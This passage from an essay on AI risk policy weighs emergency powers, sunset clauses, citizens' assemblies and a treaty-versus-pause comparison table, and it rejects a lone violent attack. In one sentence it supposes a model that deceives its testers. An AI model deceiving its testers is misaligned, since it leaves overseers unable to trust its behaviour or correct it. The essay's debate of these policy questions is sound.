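Even people who pass the earlier tests will make mistakes, so a good measure also needs a way to end it. International law has dealt with this problem for decades. Most countries have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which lets a government suspend some rights during an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must proclaim the emergency, go no further than the situation strictly requires, and tell the other parties what it has suspended and why. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. Under these conditions, it can suspend rights to free movement, assembly and privacy, but never the bans on torture, slavery and arbitrary killing.

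An AI danger still some years away might qualify. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar rule. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), it held that a government need not wait for disaster to strike before acting. It also declined to require that an emergency be temporary, a position closer to Mittiga's than to Lazar and Wallace's.

In the same case, a court accepted the danger and still rejected the response. After September 11, Britain locked up foreign terrorism suspects without trial and with no time limit. In December 2004 the law lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight to one. Most of them accepted that there was an emergency. But Britain was not detaining citizens who seemed to pose the same threat, so they concluded that the emergency could not strictly require detaining the foreigners. Parliament replaced the scheme the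 following March with restrictions short of prison.

Judges sometimes defer to the government, especially when it controls the evidence. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified forcing Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast. The Justice Department acknowledged in 2011 that a government lawyer had withheld from the Court an intelligence report that undermined this claim. A judge reviewing an order to close an AI laboratory would likewise depend on the agency and company that held the test results. International limits are weaker still in countries that haven't accepted them, such as China, which signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

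A sunset clause, which makes a measure expire on a fixed date, helps even when judges are timid, but its weakness is that renewal can be easy. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a better design in 2004. A simple majority of legislators could approve an emergency for a couple of months, but each renewal would need a larger majority, rising to 60, 70 and finally 80 percent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires 60 percent from the second extension onwards. Such rules let a minority end the emergency if it has stopped believing in the danger, though they give the same power to a minority that never believed in it.

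Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens involved much earlier. They propose that deliberative assemblies consider policies for reducing existential risk, and that the wider public approve them before they are adopted, since the public will bear the consequences. They cite theoretical work suggesting that a varied group can solve problems better than a more uniform group of abler individuals. They also expect voters to act as a fail-safe, because people are unlikely to sacrifice a billion living humans for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

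Cremer and Kemp's evidence for the fail-safe is encouraging but indirect. They note that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, but this doesn't show that an assembly could judge an AI treaty. Frightened majorities can also be reckless with other people's rights, and elected representatives sometimes offer little resistance, as when 98 senators voted for the Patriot Act. More usefully, Cremer and Kemp observe that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures. So an assembly could correct complacency as well as panic. It couldn't meet overnight to decide whether to shut down a data centre, but it could set the conditions for a shutdown in advance and review any shutdown afterwards.

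### Four responses compared

The table below applies the five tests to four responses. The treaty is one that the major powers have ratified and would enforce by airstrike as a last resort. The pause is a one-year legal halt to the largest training runs.

| | Universal surveillance | Enforced treaty | Lone attack | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it work? | Not against a state or company | Perhaps, if the major powers stay in | No | It buys time, but less if rivals continue |
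| Lawful, predictable, avoidable? | Lawful perhaps, but nobody could opt out | Yes for members, doubtful for others | No | Yes |
| Safe to trust those proposing it? | No, the watchers gain enormous power | Only with shared control | No | Mostly, though rivals may gain |
| Would informed people agree? | Very few | Many might, but one state could block it | Almost none | Many would |
| Can people challenge and undo it? | Perhaps never | The treaty, yes; a strike, no | No | Yes, it ends by itself |

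The lone attack fails every test, so people who reject it don't need to settle which one matters most. This helps in practice because someone who finds one argument unconvincing can still be dissuaded by another.

The tests conflict over the treaty, which has to be hard to leave if it is to work against superintelligence, but easy to leave if it is to be correctable. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely, but any member can withdraw on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it would. An AI treaty could let its members correct mistakes by relaxing the ban together, while making it very hard for any one of them to leave alone.

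Effectiveness can conflict with lawfulness as well. If an AI system were spreading out of control and the law gave nobody authority to cut the power, an official who cut it anyway might save everyone. Writing shutdown powers into law in advance would remove this conflict without letting officials ignore the law whenever they feel sure. Seeking agreement conflicts with urgency when other people haven't looked at the evidence. A researcher who has just seen a model deceive its testers can't learn much from the calm of people who don't know about it, and should show them the results before giving weight to their opinions.

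Applying the five tests only to remedies can also bias people towards inaction. Training a superintelligence is a drastic act too. Nobody knows whether its makers could control it, and they would gain immense power from it, so their confidence deserves little trust. Most Americans surveyed don't want anyone to build it before it is proven safe. If it killed everyone, the mistake could not be corrected. Training one is mostly legal for now, but it does badly on the other tests, and worse than the pause.

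### Passing every test and still being wrong

A senator who is badly frightened of AI might vote for the one-year pause, expecting it to work. Most of the experts she consults agree, the law is clear, she gains no power from the pause, and it ends unless Congress renews it. The pause could still turn out badly if the models were harmless or a foreign company with worse safeguards used the year to catch up. If the evidence at the time supported her vote, that outcome would be bad luck rather than a sign that fear had distorted her judgment.

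She could also pass the tests and still have distorted judgment. To decide whether the pause would work, she needs estimates of the danger and of what rivals would do, and fear may have influenced those estimates before she began. If her experts are frightened too, their agreement will hide the error. Self-distrust won't necessarily catch it either, because she isn't seeking power and so has no obvious reason to suspect herself. The last test helps most here, since a pause that expires limits the damage even if nobody notices the mistake.

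Someone can fail a test and still be right, as Ellsberg arguably was, so the tests can't replace judgment. But they do make it easier to notice when fear has changed someone's standards. A person could write down, while fairly calm, what evidence would justify a pause, a treaty or an airstrike, and which acts they would refuse at any level of danger. If they later want to approve an act they had ruled out, they can check whether new evidence or only greater fear has changed their mind.

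The check works better when other people enforce the list. Someone whose commitment to a rule is weakening is badly placed to enforce it, and may come to see the rule as cowardice. When Kirchner reportedly suggested that Stop AI abandon nonviolence, the other members didn't have to estimate the probability of extinction or decide whether he was sincere, because they had already agreed on the rule. By their account, they enforced it.
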